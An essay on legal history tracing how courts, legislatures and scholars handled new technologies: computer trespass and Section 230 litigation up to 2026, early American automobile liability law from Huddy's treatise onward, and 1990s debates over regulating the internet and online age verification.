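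### A server as land

Companies also wanted to keep unwelcome visitors off their computers. In 1997 CompuServe sued a firm that was sending junk email to its subscribers. Judge Graham, who described the issues as novel, ordered the firm to stop. The claim was for interference with movable property, which normally requires the owner to prove some harm, whereas a landowner can sue anyone who merely walks onto the land.

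*eBay v. Bidder's Edge* (2000) treated servers more like land, whose owner can sue trespassers without proving damage. Bidder's Edge collected auction listings from many sites, and its program made about 100,000 requests a day to eBay, up to 1.53 per cent of all the requests eBay received. eBay could not show that this had noticeably slowed its site. The judge still ordered Bidder's Edge to stop, because the site might suffer if many other companies did the same.

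In *Intel v. Hamidi* (2003), the California Supreme Court declined, by four votes to three, to apply the rule for land to computer systems. Kourosh Hamidi, a former Intel employee, had criticised the company in six mass emails over almost two years, some to as many as 35,000 addresses. The emails did not damage or slow Intel's computers, and the court held that an owner had to show actual or threatened harm to the system. Intel's real objection was to what the messages said, and a land rule would have let it use property law to stop criticism. The wider reading of the eBay case had lasted only three years in California, though companies could still use computer-crime law against some automated visitors.

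### What Congress did not foresee

Section 230 turned thirty in 2026 and courts still decide cases under it, so it has proved durable. Its drafters also understood their immediate problem well. They saw within weeks that the Prodigy ruling discouraged moderation, and they wrote a rule that courts could apply to services that did not yet exist. They even expected software to select content, as their definition of a protected service includes providers of tools that "pick, choose, analyze, or digest" content, or that search and organise it.

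They did not foresee who would control that software. Congress stated in the Act that online services gave users "a great degree of control" over what they received, and expected them to have more in future. In 1995 people usually chose a board and read what was there. On today's largest platforms the company's program often chooses the next item, and critics accuse companies of designing it to keep people watching. Researchers had built a system in 1994 that recommended discussion-group messages by predicting how readers would rate them, but it would be unfair to expect legislators to have guessed that such systems would become the main way of reading online. They could have set a date for reviewing the law, as Morrison had proposed for railway tolls, but they did not.

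Courts now disagree about whether a service's recommendation of a user's post still counts as somebody else's information. *Anderson v. TikTok* (2024) concerned a ten-year-old girl who died after TikTok recommended videos of a choking "challenge". A federal appeals court held that the company's recommendations were its own speech, which Section 230 did not protect, according to Cahill's *N.Y. Appellate Court Holds That Section 230 and First Amendment Protect Social* (2025). A New York appeals court rejected this reasoning in 2025 and warned, in a passage quoted in the Technology & Marketing Law Blog's *Social Media Services Aren't Liable for Buffalo Mass-Shooting*, that the TikTok ruling would make services liable for every defamatory post on their platforms. The warning is partly justified, because almost every large service ranks posts. But a court could hold a company responsible for recommending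 a post without making it responsible for merely storing one.

New York's highest court reviewed the 2025 decision in November 2026. Survivors of a racist mass shooting in Buffalo and relatives of the victims claimed that social media companies had designed addictive products that helped to radicalise the killer. Peltz (2026), in *Social media firms not liable for the 2022 Buffalo mass shooting*, reports that the companies won by four votes to three. For Meta, Alphabet and Reddit, the majority held that the killings were not a foreseeable result of how the three companies had designed their platforms, and it did not rely on Section 230.

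Goldman (2026), in *NY's Highest Court Says Social Media Services Aren't Liable for Buffalo Shooting*, points out that the majority limited this reasoning to a case where the product had allegedly harmed the killer and not the plaintiffs directly. The court's existing test, from *Zeran*, protects a publisher's traditional editorial functions. Judge Caitlin Halligan, whose vote decided the case, thought the test did little to settle whether the conduct of modern platforms counts as such a function.

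Other plaintiffs claim that the platforms harmed them directly. In March 2026, a federal judge in California dismissed a claim over fraudulent advertisements because the plaintiffs had not alleged that Meta helped to create them (Eslinger, 2026, *Meta Gets Class Suit Over Scam Investment Ads Axed, For Now*). But Meta and Google lost a trial in Los Angeles over harm to a young woman's mental health. According to Law360's *Meta Says Section 230 Foils Social Media Addiction Verdict*, Meta argues that the verdict should be overturned because she was addicted to other people's content, not to the platforms themselves. Separating the two is difficult because an endless feed needs content to hold anyone's attention.

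In August, the Ninth Circuit's *People of the State of California v. Meta Platforms, Inc* (2026) reduced Section 230's practical value. The judges held that the section, which courts had often called an immunity, is only a defence to liability and gives no right to avoid a trial. A company that fails to get a claim dismissed must therefore normally wait until the case ends to appeal. About 2,400 lawsuits over addictive design could go ahead, according to The Next Web's *The Ninth Circuit let 2,400 addiction lawsuits proceed without touching Section 230* (2026).

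In *Ninth Circuit Ruling Will Force Online Platforms That Host User Speech to*, Cope (2026) objects that small services cannot afford long lawsuits and will delete users' posts to avoid them. Long lawsuits are expensive, but a service can still ask the trial judge to dismiss a claim at the start, and the judge in the addiction cases had already held that Section 230 blocked some of the claims.

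## Treatises and law journals: the automobile from 1905 to 1949

In 1905 Xenophon Huddy, a New York lawyer, could describe every reported American case on the liability of car drivers in a four-page article. He predicted that judges would make special rules for cars because so many were "constantly whizzing through villages, towns, cities". In 1936 Richard Nixon, the future president and then a law student at Duke University, quoted this prediction in *Changing Rules of Liability in Automobile Accident Litigation* and thought it had largely come true.

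Huddy followed the article with a treatise in 1906. New editions appeared every few years until well after cars outnumbered carriages, so a reader can compare what lawyers thought car law was about at different times.

### A carriage, or a vicious dog?

The second edition of Huddy's treatise *The Law of Automobiles* (1909) discussed the car as a carriage, as a possibly dangerous machine and as something that frightened horses.

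Old statutes, deeds and wills used the word "carriage", and judges had to decide whether it covered cars. In 1908 a New Jersey court considered a deed that reserved a strip of land as a carriageway forever. It held that cars could use the strip, citing the English bicycle case *Taylor v Goodwin* and a definition from Huddy's book. The same year, the highest court in Massachusetts held that a town's duty to keep its roads safe for "carriages" did not require it to do anything extra for cars. In an English case, a man's will let his wife, daughter and son choose in turn from his carriages, and he later bought two motor cars. Lawyers for all three argued that a car was a carriage. The judge disagreed, and the cars went with the rest of the estate.

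Huddy sensibly concluded that the answer depended on what the person using the word meant by it. But he thought the Massachusetts ruling was too narrow, because cars already made up much of the traffic that the roads were supposed to serve.

More money depended on whether a car was dangerous in itself, like explosives or a vicious animal. Someone who knowingly kept a vicious dog was normally strictly liable if it bit a visitor. Lawyers for people injured by cars wanted the same rule for what one writer called "devil wagons".

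Almost all the courts refused. In *Lewis v. Amorous* (1907), which Huddy quotes in his preface, Judge Powell of Georgia wrote that the danger came from "the ferocity of those who drive them", and that cars were usually harmless until a human being intervened. He said that few Georgia judges could afford a car on their pay, but that some had ridden in one and found that it sometimes would not move at all. He would not class cars with "bad dogs, vicious bulls, evil disposed mules and the like". Huddy agreed with him about the law but defended the reliability of the modern car.

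The comparison with a dog is weak because a parked car seldom hurts anybody. A dog can bite while its owner is asleep, so strict liability gives people a reason not to keep a vicious one. But Powell's argument would also apply to dynamite, which is usually harmless until somebody sets it off, and many courts made people who blasted with it pay for the damage however careful they had been. The Supreme Court of Washington had a better answer in *Jones v. Hoge* (1907). It kept cars out of the class of locomotives, gunpowder and dynamite, but expected drivers to take care in proportion to the danger. That was a reasonable rule for a machine that many people were going to use and that a careful driver could usually control.

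The refusal also protected owners who had not been driving. In *Cunningham v. Castle* (1908), a New York chauffeur borrowed his employer's car for a night out and hit the plaintiff. The court held that the owner was not liable, since the chauffeur was out for his own pleasure and a car was no more dangerous than a carriage, a gun or a sailing boat. Judge Houghton, dissenting, pointed out that the legislature had thought cars dangerous enough to require registration, licences and speed limits. He compared the loan to a railway official lending an engineer a locomotive for a private trip.

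Florida is the only state to have fully adopted the minority view that the car is a dangerous instrumentality. Its highest court did so in 1920 and made owners liable for people who drove with their permission. Nixon wrote that Florida had imposed this liability only until 1931, but its courts still apply the doctrine today.

### Frightened horses

Much of the early litigation concerned cars that had not touched anybody. On 10 May 1902 a man named Brown was driving a buggy down the narrow approach to a bridge over the Wabash at Attica, Indiana, when a red car with a canopy, eight and a half feet high, came towards him. He said it was the first of its kind in the community. His horse took fright, and he and his companion called and signalled to the driver to stop until they could reach a side street 230 feet from the bridge. According to Brown, the car kept coming at 20 miles an hour. At that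 speed it would cover 230 feet in about eight seconds, while a buggy at eight miles an hour would need about 20. The horse bolted and threw Brown out of the buggy.

In *Indiana Springs Co. v. Brown* (1905), Judge Hadley upheld a verdict for Brown but rejected the idea that horses had a better right to the road. A highway was open to new kinds of vehicle, even ones that inconvenienced people who travelled in the old way. Each driver owed the other reasonable care, and what was reasonable depended on the place, the traffic, the temper of the horse and how familiar the machine was. The car's owner argued that nobody had shown its driver knew what was frightening the horse, which Hadley said was "not argument".

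In the same year, Justice Williams (1905) revived a claim in *Murphy v. Wait* that a New York trial judge had thrown out. The plaintiff's husband had got down from their wagon, raised a hand to an approaching car and taken the horse by the bit. The car stopped once and then came on, and the wagon overturned in a ditch with the plaintiff in it. Less than a month before the accident, New York had amended its law to make drivers stop at such a signal. Williams thought a jury could also find the driver negligent under the older common law. He wrote that cars had a right to the road, but "horses will also continue to be used for a time at least".

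The Kansas case *McDonald v. Yoder* depended on what the driver should have noticed. Miss Yoder was riding through the small town of Earleton when a car turned a corner 250 or 300 feet away and came up the middle of the road at ten to thirteen miles an hour. Her horse ran towards a tree with a low branch, and she jumped off and was hurt. The driver, McDonald, testified that he had never seen her. Justice Smith (1909) observed that this testimony might have made McDonald look reckless, since several witnesses had seen the horse plainly and he had a duty to look.

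Smith was applying a Kansas Act of 1903 that required "every reasonable precaution" against frightening horses. Huddy found a less serious clause in the same Act, which preserved the right of any "political chauffeur" to drive an "automobilious band-wagon" at whatever speed he liked.

The general rule in these cases, that everyone on the road must take reasonable care, has lasted, but the detailed rules about stopping for a raised hand lost most of their use once horses left the roads. Some judges had expected this. In 1905 California's Supreme Court upheld a county's ban on driving cars on country roads at night, but added that the ban might become unreasonable once cars were common and horses had got used to them.

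### From 364 pages to 1,348

*The law applied to motor vehicles* (1911) includes, according to its full title, all the cases reported in the first ten years of motoring. Such complete coverage soon became impossible. Huddy's treatise had 364 pages in its second edition and 1,348 in its sixth, which Arthur Curtis edited in 1922.

*The Law of Automobiles* (Huddy and Curtis, 1922) reprints the preface Curtis wrote for the fifth edition in 1919. Curtis praised Huddy as a pioneer whose outline had been good enough for four editions. But by 1919 the outline had partly "collapsed under the bulk of court decisions", and Curtis had rearranged and rewritten most of the book. He thought it would have been beyond the bounds of common sense to predict so many cases in 1906.

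In his 1906 preface, Huddy called it certain that cars would cause "a vast amount of litigation", and in 1909 he expected automobile law to outgrow railroad law. He was less successful at predicting what the litigation would be about, as a rough comparison of the two tables of contents suggests.

| Subject | 1909 edition | 1922 edition |
|---|---|---|
| What a car is in law | 30 pages | 37 pages |
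| History of cars and car law | 8 pages | 6 pages |
| Defending speeding charges | 14 pages | 9 pages, in a chapter on crimes |
| Frightening horses | 6 pages | At least 28 pages |
| Collisions with pedestrians | 10 pages, shared with other subjects | 62 pages, and another chapter on careless pedestrians |
| Owner's liability for the driver | 20 pages | 88 pages |
| Guests and passengers | 5 pages, in another chapter | 37 pages |
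| Makers of cars | 15 pages | 23 pages |
| Collisions with streetcars | No chapter | More than 40 pages |
| Insurance | No chapter | 30 pages |
| Forfeiture of cars used to break the law | No chapter | About 10 pages |

Classifying the car in law was an early and fairly small problem, taking up about a tenth of the main text in 1909 and about 3 per cent by 1922. The chapters that had grown most by then dealt with people hit by cars, passengers and the owner's liability.

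The pages on horses show the limits of such figures. Americans had more than ten million cars in 1922, yet the chapter on frightening horses had more than quadrupled in length since 1909 and filled a slightly larger share of the book. A treatise writer keeps old cases until a court or legislature overrules them, so a chapter's length reflects how many rulings have accumulated and may be a poor guide to what people are currently suing over. Nearly all of these rulings also came from appeals, so most disputes are missing.

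A treatise writer also has readers to please. Huddy thanked "gentlemen prominently interested in automobiling" for their encouragement and the *Horseless Age*, a trade magazine, for its help. He sometimes criticized reckless motorists harshly, but he also wrote that the rulings on dangerous machines had put a constitutional limit on how legislatures could regulate cars. That claim was closer to advocacy, because his own footnotes quote a Massachusetts decision that allowed the state to ban cars from particular roads. Like a parliamentary debate, his book is better evidence of which arguments were available than of how many people accepted them, and it cannot show what happened on the road.

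The railway treatises of the previous century were organized differently. Leonard Shelford arranged the 1846 edition of his English book around the Acts on companies, the purchase of land and the building of lines. Isaac Redfield's American treatise of 1858 likewise covered charters, shares and land before carriers and accidents. Clients met the problems in this order, because promoters needed legal powers, investors and a route before trains could run and cause accidents. A motorist could buy a car and drive it on existing roads, so Huddy could begin with the vehicle and its driver and did not need a long account of how to form a company.

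### What had happened to horse-and-buggy law by 1936

Nixon noticed that judges insisted, almost without exception, that the rules for cars were those of the horse and buggy, while they were changing how much care people had to take and weakening the principle that a person pays only for his own fault.

Part of the change was a struggle between judges and juries. When the legal test is only whether someone behaved like a reasonable person, the jury normally decides. When a fixed rule applies, such as a duty to stop before a railway crossing, the judge can end the case as soon as the evidence shows that the claimant broke it. Defendants wanted fixed rules because juries tended to favour the injured, who won about two thirds of the verdicts in four cities that a Columbia University committee studied in 1932.

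A fixed rule was so useful to defendants because, under the doctrine of contributory negligence, people whose own carelessness had helped cause their injury recovered nothing. Before the car, many courts had expected buggy drivers to look and listen at railway crossings. They adopted a stricter rule from Pennsylvania for motorists, who also had to stop.

The United States Supreme Court went further in *Baltimore & Ohio Railroad v. Goodman* (1927). A train had killed a truck driver at a crossing where a building blocked his view, although he had slowed to five or six miles an hour. Justice Oliver Wendell Holmes wrote that a driver must stop and get out to look if he could not otherwise be sure that no train was dangerously near. Holmes wanted courts to settle such standards once and for all instead of leaving them to each jury.

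Seven years later the Court heard the case of John Pokora, who had stopped his truck at a crossing in Illinois where standing box cars hid part of the line. He listened, heard nothing and drove on, and a train hit him. The lower courts had rejected his claim because he had not got out to look. In *Pokora v. Wabash Railway* (1934), Justice Benjamin Cardozo explained why getting out might have been useless. If a driver needs 20 seconds to walk back from the track, start the truck and reach the rails, a train at 30 miles an hour covers 880 feet in that time, so a train that was not in view when he looked could hit him as he crossed. The Court sent the case back for a jury to decide.

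Nixon read *Pokora* more carefully than the lawyers who took it as the end of all fixed standards. Cardozo had rejected only Holmes's rule in *Goodman*, and had advised caution about making rules with "no background of experience" behind them. Holmes's rule would have suited a man on foot, who can look and cross at once. The Supreme Court took seven years to correct it, and many state courts made exceptions to their own crossing rules both before and after *Goodman*.

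The law on driving at night followed the same pattern. In 1909 a Wisconsin court held that a driver who hit an unlighted object was negligent unless he had been going slowly enough to stop within the range of his headlights. Most states adopted this rule, but courts then began to excuse drivers in bad weather or when the obstacle was unexpected. Some courts abandoned the rule entirely and let juries decide whether the driver had been negligent. When Nixon wrote, legislatures in several states were restoring the rule by statute.

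Juries and judges also found ways around contributory negligence. Under the traditional rule, a pedestrian who lost $1,000 in an accident that was 30 per cent his own fault received nothing. If the driver had a "last clear chance" to avoid him, the courts ignored his carelessness and he received the full $1,000. Wisconsin and Mississippi had passed general statutes that reduced damages in proportion to fault, which would give him $700. Nixon admitted that a jury's percentages would be guesses, but thought them more rational than all or nothing. According to a Baltimore judge he cites, some juries were already reducing damages in this way without telling the court.

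### The family car

In 1909 Huddy wrote that the courts had settled that an owner who lent out his car did not have to pay for the borrower's accidents. This rule suited a time when the owner was usually rich and either drove himself or employed a chauffeur, for whose driving on the job he was liable as an employer. It worked much less well by the 1920s, when sons and daughters took the family car out for the evening and an injured stranger might find that the driver had no money.

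Many courts responded with the family purpose doctrine. They reasoned that a father who kept a car for his family's enjoyment was in the business of providing it, and that a son out driving for fun was his agent in that business. New York's highest court ridiculed this reasoning in 1917, saying it had never heard anyone argue that a man who let his family use his boat or golf clubs had gone into the business of amusing them.

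That objection is hard to answer as a matter of agency law. But the courts that adopted the doctrine mainly wanted a defendant who could pay. Tennessee's court admitted this in 1918, when it put practical justice ahead of "some esoteric theory" of agency. That admission is the best evidence for Nixon's view that judges were stretching old categories on purpose. By 1936 six states had passed statutes making owners liable for anyone who drove with their consent, and courts in five of those states had previously rejected the family purpose doctrine. Nixon concluded that a partial remedy from judges may delay a complete one from the legislature, though six states are too few to prove it.

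Most owners who could have paid damages now had insurance, which usually covered anyone who drove with the owner's permission. This turned some legislatures against injured passengers, because a guest in a friend's car could sue the friend and expect an insurer to pay, so both might be willing to blame the driving. From 1927 to 1936, seventeen states barred non-paying guests from claiming for ordinary negligence. Fault therefore became more important in passengers' claims, even as it was becoming less important in claims by strangers in the street.

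### What the early writers missed

Huddy deserves some credit on the liability of car makers. In 1909 he could find no reported case about it, but he gave the subject a chapter and wrote that the decisions were "bound to arrive". He imagined a steering gear that broke without warning and sent a car off the road, and he blamed the maker. But in the same chapter he quoted the accepted English rule that someone who built and sold a carriage normally owed nothing to the people who later used it, unless the seller knew of a hidden danger or the thing was dangerous by nature. He did not explain how an injured motorist could get past that rule.

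New York's highest court did so in *MacPherson v. Buick Motor Co.* (1916). Donald MacPherson had bought a Buick from a dealer and was hurt when the wooden spokes of a wheel crumbled. Buick had bought the wheel from another company and had not inspected it properly. Buick argued that it owed MacPherson no duty because his contract was with the dealer. Cardozo, then a judge of that court, answered that a maker must take care if its product will clearly endanger people when badly made and it knows that someone other than the buyer will use it. Buick's buyer was the dealer, the one person almost certain not to drive the car. Cardozo saw no reason to follow precedents "from the days of travel by stage coach".

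The chief judge dissented with another argument that likened the car to a carriage. He reasoned that the Buick had been going eight miles an hour, that at that speed a bad wheel was no more dangerous on a car than on a carriage, and that a carriage's maker would not have been liable. Cardozo considered the car's intended use, noting that it could go fifty miles an hour and had seats for three. His reasoning is also consistent with *Lewis v. Amorous*, although Powell called the car harmless in that case and Cardozo called it dangerous, because Powell was asking whether a sound car was a menace without a bad driver, while Cardozo was asking whether a defective car was a menace even with a good one.

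Other American courts gradually followed *MacPherson*, and its principle still applies. Yet the treatise Curtis edited, published six years after the decision, had only about two pages on the maker's liability for injuries. Most of its chapter on manufacturers concerned their contracts with dealers. Even a specialist who knew the case may not have foreseen how influential it would become.

Insurance was a clearer oversight. Huddy's 1909 contents list had no entry for it, although insurers had been selling policies to American motorists since the late 1890s. Massachusetts made liability insurance compulsory from 1927, but no other state did so until New York in 1956. That delay is hard to excuse, because people in the field knew by the 1930s that many injured people could collect nothing from the drivers who had hit them.

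It would be unfair to blame the early writers for missing police searches, because a lawyer in 1906 would have had to foresee both the spread of the car and national prohibition of alcohol. Huddy had sections on illegal police methods and stopwatch evidence, but these concerned speeding. Prohibition, which began in 1920, gave officers a new reason to stop cars. In December 1921 federal agents without a warrant pulled over George Carroll's Oldsmobile on the road to Grand Rapids, tore open the upholstery and found 68 bottles of whisky and gin. The Supreme Court upheld the search in *Carroll v. United States* (1925), reasoning that a car could be gone before an officer came back with a warrant. Officers still needed probable cause, meaning good grounds to believe that the car carried something illegal. Courts still apply this exception to the warrant requirement, and it affects far more drivers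 than the question of whether a car is a carriage.

In 1949, when the United States had more than 40 million motor vehicles, Willard Hurst wrote in a manuscript he never published that the law's response to them had been largely unplanned. In his view, legislators and judges had dealt with registration, roads and accidents as each became pressing, and had rarely asked what a country that depended on cars would need. Successive editions of Huddy's treatise fit that description well, adding chapters on insurance and forfeiture once there were enough cases to fill them.

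It is less clear that planning would have worked. A legislature that drew up a complete motor code in 1906 would probably have written it around horses and chauffeurs, as Huddy did. The complaint is stronger for the later years. By 1932 the Columbia committee had measured how badly the system treated the injured and had proposed a compensation scheme that did not depend on fault. No American state had adopted such a scheme for car accidents by 1949, when Hurst wrote.

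## Predictions on record: scholars on the early internet

Willard Hurst could look back on fifty years of cars when he judged the law on them. In the 1990s a few American writers, most of them lawyers, tried to judge the law of the internet in advance. They disagreed about whether the internet needed its own law and whether governments could enforce any law there. They published under their own names, and some of their claims are definite enough to check.

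### The law of the horse

The organisers of a University of Chicago conference asked Frank Easterbrook, a federal appeals judge, to talk about property in cyberspace. In *Cyberspace and the Law of the Horse* (1996), he replied that they might as well have asked him to talk about the law of the horse. Courts decide many cases about horse kicks, horse sales and the vets who treat horses. But he argued that a student who read every case on kicks would still not understand the law of injuries, and would do better to learn the general rules and then apply them to horses.

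He also thought lawyers understood computers too poorly to design special rules for them. He wrote that their predictions about new technology were "highly likely to be false" and that whatever he knew himself would be out of date in five years, if not five months. The law had not even adapted to the photocopier. Publishers asked people to send in 50 cents for each page they copied, but hardly anyone did, partly because nobody could tell when copying was free.

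Easterbrook still recommended some rules, based on the economist Ronald Coase's idea that a right tends to end up with whoever values it most if its ownership is clear and bargaining is easy. If the law lets authors control the electronic transmission of their work, and free distribution turns out to be best, they can permit it. But if the law lets everyone transmit the work, and charging a fee turns out to be best, an author would need a contract with every person who might pass it on. Easterbrook therefore favored giving authors the right, because the first mistake is easier to undo.

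Like Morrison's plan to revise railway tolls every twenty years, this was a rule for people who knew they could not predict the future. It worked where owners were easy to find. Programmers gave away open-source software, and from 2002 authors could use standard Creative Commons licences to permit copying in advance. It worked badly for old books whose owners nobody could trace. A court, not bargaining, settled the dispute over Google's scanning of millions of library books, holding in 2015 that Google needed no permission to make them searchable and show short extracts.

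Easterbrook's most specific proposal was that each digital file should carry its own terms for copying and payment, which programs would read and apply. YouTube has run something similar since 2007. Its software compares uploaded videos with a database of protected works, and the owner of a matched work can block the video or leave it up and collect advertising money. Unlike in Easterbrook's proposal, one company designed the system, and the terms are in its database instead of in the files. But he had seen that computers would lower the cost of making deals as well as the cost of copying, when many people noticed only the copying.

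Easterbrook was half right about domain names. In 1996 anybody could register a famous name first, and www.clinton96.org led to a satire of the president's campaign. He wanted people to bid for names and resell them. A large resale market did develop, although new .com names still go to whoever asks first. General law was not enough to protect other people's trademarks, so Congress passed a statute specifically for domain names in 1999, and ICANN, the body that manages them, set up an arbitration scheme. General law was not enough for online libel either, and Congress had already replaced it with Section 230 in 1996, the year Easterbrook's article appeared.

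One of his own predictions was wrong, which supports his low opinion of lawyers' predictions. He wrote that China "must follow the international consensus" if it wanted to connect to the rest of the network. China connected but filtered what came in, and it now has more than a billion users.

He also predicted that courts would enforce standard terms that a buyer could not negotiate, and he helped make that prediction come true. In June 1996 he wrote the judgment in *ProCD v. Zeidenberg*, which enforced the licence terms inside a box of software.

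### Cyberspace as a separate country

John Perry Barlow, a former cattle rancher and Grateful Dead lyricist, co-founded the Electronic Frontier Foundation. He was in Davos in February 1996 when President Clinton signed the Act that banned indecency online. In *A Declaration of the Independence of Cyberspace*, Barlow (1996) told the world's governments that they had "no sovereignty where we gather" and no means of enforcement that anyone online needed to fear. He wrote that China, Germany, Singapore and others were putting up "guard posts at the frontiers of Cyberspace", which might work for a short time but would fail in the end.

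The next year, in *Reno v. ACLU*, the Supreme Court gave Barlow the result he wanted on indecency, although he had told the government to leave the internet alone.

Barlow also wrote in 1994 that everything people knew about intellectual property was wrong, because nobody could control digital copies. His forecast looked good for a while. A court order led the file-sharing service Napster to shut down in 2001, but the copying went on, and worldwide revenue from recorded music fell by about 40 per cent between 1999 and 2014. Paid streaming then raised revenue above its old peak, not adjusted for inflation. Twenty years later, Barlow still cited the copyright wars as evidence that the internet tends towards independence, according to Wired's *It's Been 20 Years Since This Man Declared Cyberspace Independence* (2016), but they are better evidence that copying is hard to stop than that copyright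 is dead.

The lawyers David Johnson and David Post made a more careful case for leaving the internet alone. They argued that law normally depends on territory, and that the internet had broken each link between the two. A government could not inspect the messages crossing its border because there were too many. A website in Brazil affected Brazilians no more than an equally accessible one in Belgium. Users often did not know which country a website was in, so they could not know whose law to obey. And if Minnesota could regulate a foreign gambling site because its residents could reach it, Singapore and Iraq could regulate every American site for the same reason.

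Johnson and Post (1996), in *Law and Borders*, therefore proposed treating cyberspace as a separate place, with screens and passwords as its border. The people who ran and used each part of it would make the rules there, and governments would defer to them, much as they let churches and stock exchanges run their own affairs. Governments would not defer to rules that damaged the vital interests of outsiders.

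This part of the article is a recommendation, so later events can't prove it wrong. But Johnson and Post also predicted that national controls on information were "likely to prove futile", at least in countries that wanted to take part in world trade. They also predicted that banking and securities regulators would probably lose their fight to apply local rules.

### Goldsmith's reply

Jack Goldsmith, a law professor at Chicago, thought they had misunderstood how law already worked across borders. In *Against Cyberanarchy* (1998), he pointed out that countries had long regulated foreign conduct that did harm at home. American courts had applied American competition law to London insurers for conduct in London that was legal there.

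He imagined a Seattle company that sells digital copies of *Lady Chatterley's Lover* to customers anywhere. One buyer lives in Singapore, which (in the example) bans the book as pornography. Singapore can declare that the company has broken its law, but it can do little about it unless the company has staff or property there, or an American court agrees to help. So the company does not have to obey every law in the world. But Singapore can still make the book harder to get by putting pressure on the buyer, the internet provider and the bank that handles the payment, which are all within its reach.

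Some people would still get it, but Goldsmith did not think that mattered much. Teenagers get into bars with fake IDs, but nobody concludes that age limits are useless. A rule works if it makes the activity difficult enough.

Both sides cited CompuServe's experience in Germany. In December 1995 Bavarian officials threatened to prosecute the company over discussion groups that broke German pornography law. CompuServe could not block the groups in Germany alone, so it blocked them for all its customers. Johnson and Post's side saw this as the result of one country trying to regulate the internet. Goldsmith noted that CompuServe then gave its German customers blocking software and looked for a way to filter by country. He expected such techniques to get cheaper and better until a website could control where it was read, much as a newspaper can choose where to sell its copies.

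### What national governments did

The first good test came in Paris in 2000. Two French groups sued Yahoo because its American auction site offered Nazi memorabilia, which was illegal to display for sale in France. Yahoo answered that it could not tell which visitors were French. A panel of experts told the court that about 70 per cent of them could be identified from their internet addresses, and around 90 per cent if the site also asked visitors where they were. The judge ordered Yahoo to keep French users out or pay daily fines. Yahoo argued that an American court should not enforce the order, but soon banned most of the items everywhere.

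Goldsmith was right that a court could act even though filters were imperfect. But Yahoo's decision also changed what Americans could buy, which was the spillover Johnson and Post had complained about.

Filtering by country then became routine. In 2011 the English High Court ordered BT, the country's largest internet provider, to block Newzbin, a site that helped people find pirated films, and film and music companies obtained many similar orders. From 2006 the United States acted against online gambling by forbidding payment companies to handle the bets. China built the most extensive controls of all while becoming one of the world's largest trading nations, so Johnson and Post's forecast was wrong even with the exception they made for countries outside world trade.

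These scholars were right that a determined user could appear to be somewhere else. When Britain began requiring pornographic sites to check ages in July 2025, apps that disguise a user's location rose to the top of the download charts. How much these apps weaken the law depends on how many children use them, and download figures do not include users' ages.

Goldsmith was less accurate about how far foreign law would reach. He called the threat of liability in an unexpected country "relatively insignificant". In 2002 Australia's highest court let a Melbourne businessman, Joseph Gutnick, sue the American publisher Dow Jones in Australia over an article it had put online from New Jersey. Dow Jones could hardly call Australia unexpected, since about 1,700 of the site's subscribers had paid with Australian credit cards, though they were a tiny part of a readership of more than half a million.

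The EU's General Data Protection Regulation went much further. Since May 2018 it has covered companies anywhere that offer goods or services to people in the EU or monitor their behaviour there. The maximum fine is 4 per cent of worldwide turnover or €20 million, whichever is higher. Some American newspapers, including the *Los Angeles Times*, responded by blocking European readers, which they could do only because the filtering Goldsmith had expected now existed.

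Enforcement has matched his distinction between making a law and being able to apply it. Meta has a large subsidiary in Dublin, and the Irish regulator fined it €1.2 billion in 2023. Clearview AI, an American company that built a face-recognition database from online photographs, has no European office. Regulators in several countries have fined it tens of millions of euros and have had great difficulty collecting.

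Post (2002), in *Against "Against Cyberanarchy"*, answered that rules which had worked when a few transactions crossed borders might not work when nearly all of them did. This was his side's best argument. Large companies now employ whole departments to comply with the laws of dozens of countries. Small websites usually ignore most of those laws without being penalized, as Goldsmith would have expected.

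Johnson and Post also foresaw that much of the law people met online would be private. Large platforms now write their own rules on speech and decide far more disputes than any court. The two lawyers were not very worried about this power because users who disliked the rules could easily leave. It was easy to leave a discussion group in 1996, but it is much harder to leave a network where someone stores photographs and keeps in touch with friends and customers.

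### Lessig on software as regulation

Lawrence Lessig, who had been Easterbrook's colleague at Chicago, heard the horse speech in person and answered it three years later. In *The Law of the Horse*, Lessig (1999) argued that the internet could teach lawyers something general about how rules work.

He wrote that four things restrain what people do: law, social norms, prices and the physical world, which he called architecture. A government that wants to reduce smoking can ban it, pay for advertisements that make it embarrassing, tax cigarettes or order manufacturers to cut the nicotine. Online, software takes the place of the physical world. A password page, like a locked door, stops people at the time instead of relying on punishment later.

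Lessig argued that programmers had chosen the internet's design and could choose another, and that a government could make them do so. People who thought the internet was beyond regulation had assumed that its design was fixed. Lessig's argument explains the events in China and France better than Goldsmith's legal analysis does on its own. Yet in the same article Lessig wrote that nations had lost much of their control over content, as if the First Amendment had been "wired into the phones". That was a fair description of 1999, but his own theory gave reasons to doubt that the loss of control would last.

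Lessig was indirectly right about privacy. Engineers were developing P3P, a standard that would let a browser negotiate with websites over personal data. Lessig doubted it would succeed unless the law first gave people ownership of their data, because websites had no reason to bargain for something they could take for free. The United States created no such right, few websites used P3P properly, and its sponsors eventually abandoned it.

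His warning about copyright was partly right. He expected publishers to use software to prevent copying that the law allowed, and e-book sellers did limit lending and copying this way. But Apple removed copying restrictions from the songs in its online shop in 2009, because customers disliked them and record companies had agreed to the change. Prices and norms can restrain programmers too, as his own scheme implies.

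### Keeping children from adult material

Lessig's most detailed example was a law to keep children away from pornography. Shop staff can usually tell by looking that a customer is a child, but a website in 1999 received only a request from a computer, which didn't show the user's age. Congress had passed two laws that in practice made adults prove their age, and the courts had blocked both.

He proposed putting the burden on the child's browser. Browser makers would have to include a "kids-mode", which a parent could switch on and protect with a password. The browser would then tell each website only that the user was a minor. Sites would have to block material harmful to minors and collect no personal data from these visitors. Adult users would not have to do anything. To enforce the law, the FBI could run a program that browsed the web in kids-mode and reported any site that failed to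 block the harmful material.

Lessig thought such a law would be cheap, because two companies made 90 per cent of browsers, and constitutional, because it burdened adults so little. He compared it with digital identity cards for adults, which he thought would also work. But the cards might record name, sex and citizenship, and governments would find other uses for them.

No American legislature passed anything very close to this for 26 years, until California did in October 2025. *AB 1856* (2026), by the state Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, explains that from January 2027 parents will be able to set up a child's device to send apps the child's age bracket, one of four, without identifying the child. The law does not require anyone to upload an identity document or scan a face, according to the IEEE Standards Association's *California's Online Age Verification Bill*.

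| | Lessig's proposal (1999) | Texas law (upheld 2025) | California law (from 2027) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where it applies | Websites | Websites with a large share of sexual material | Mainly apps |
| Who has to do something | Parents who want the filter | Every visitor | Whoever sets up the device |
| What the site or app learns | The user is a child | The user has proved to be an adult | The user's age bracket |
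| Simple way around it | Use a device without the setting | Appear to be in another state | Enter a false age |

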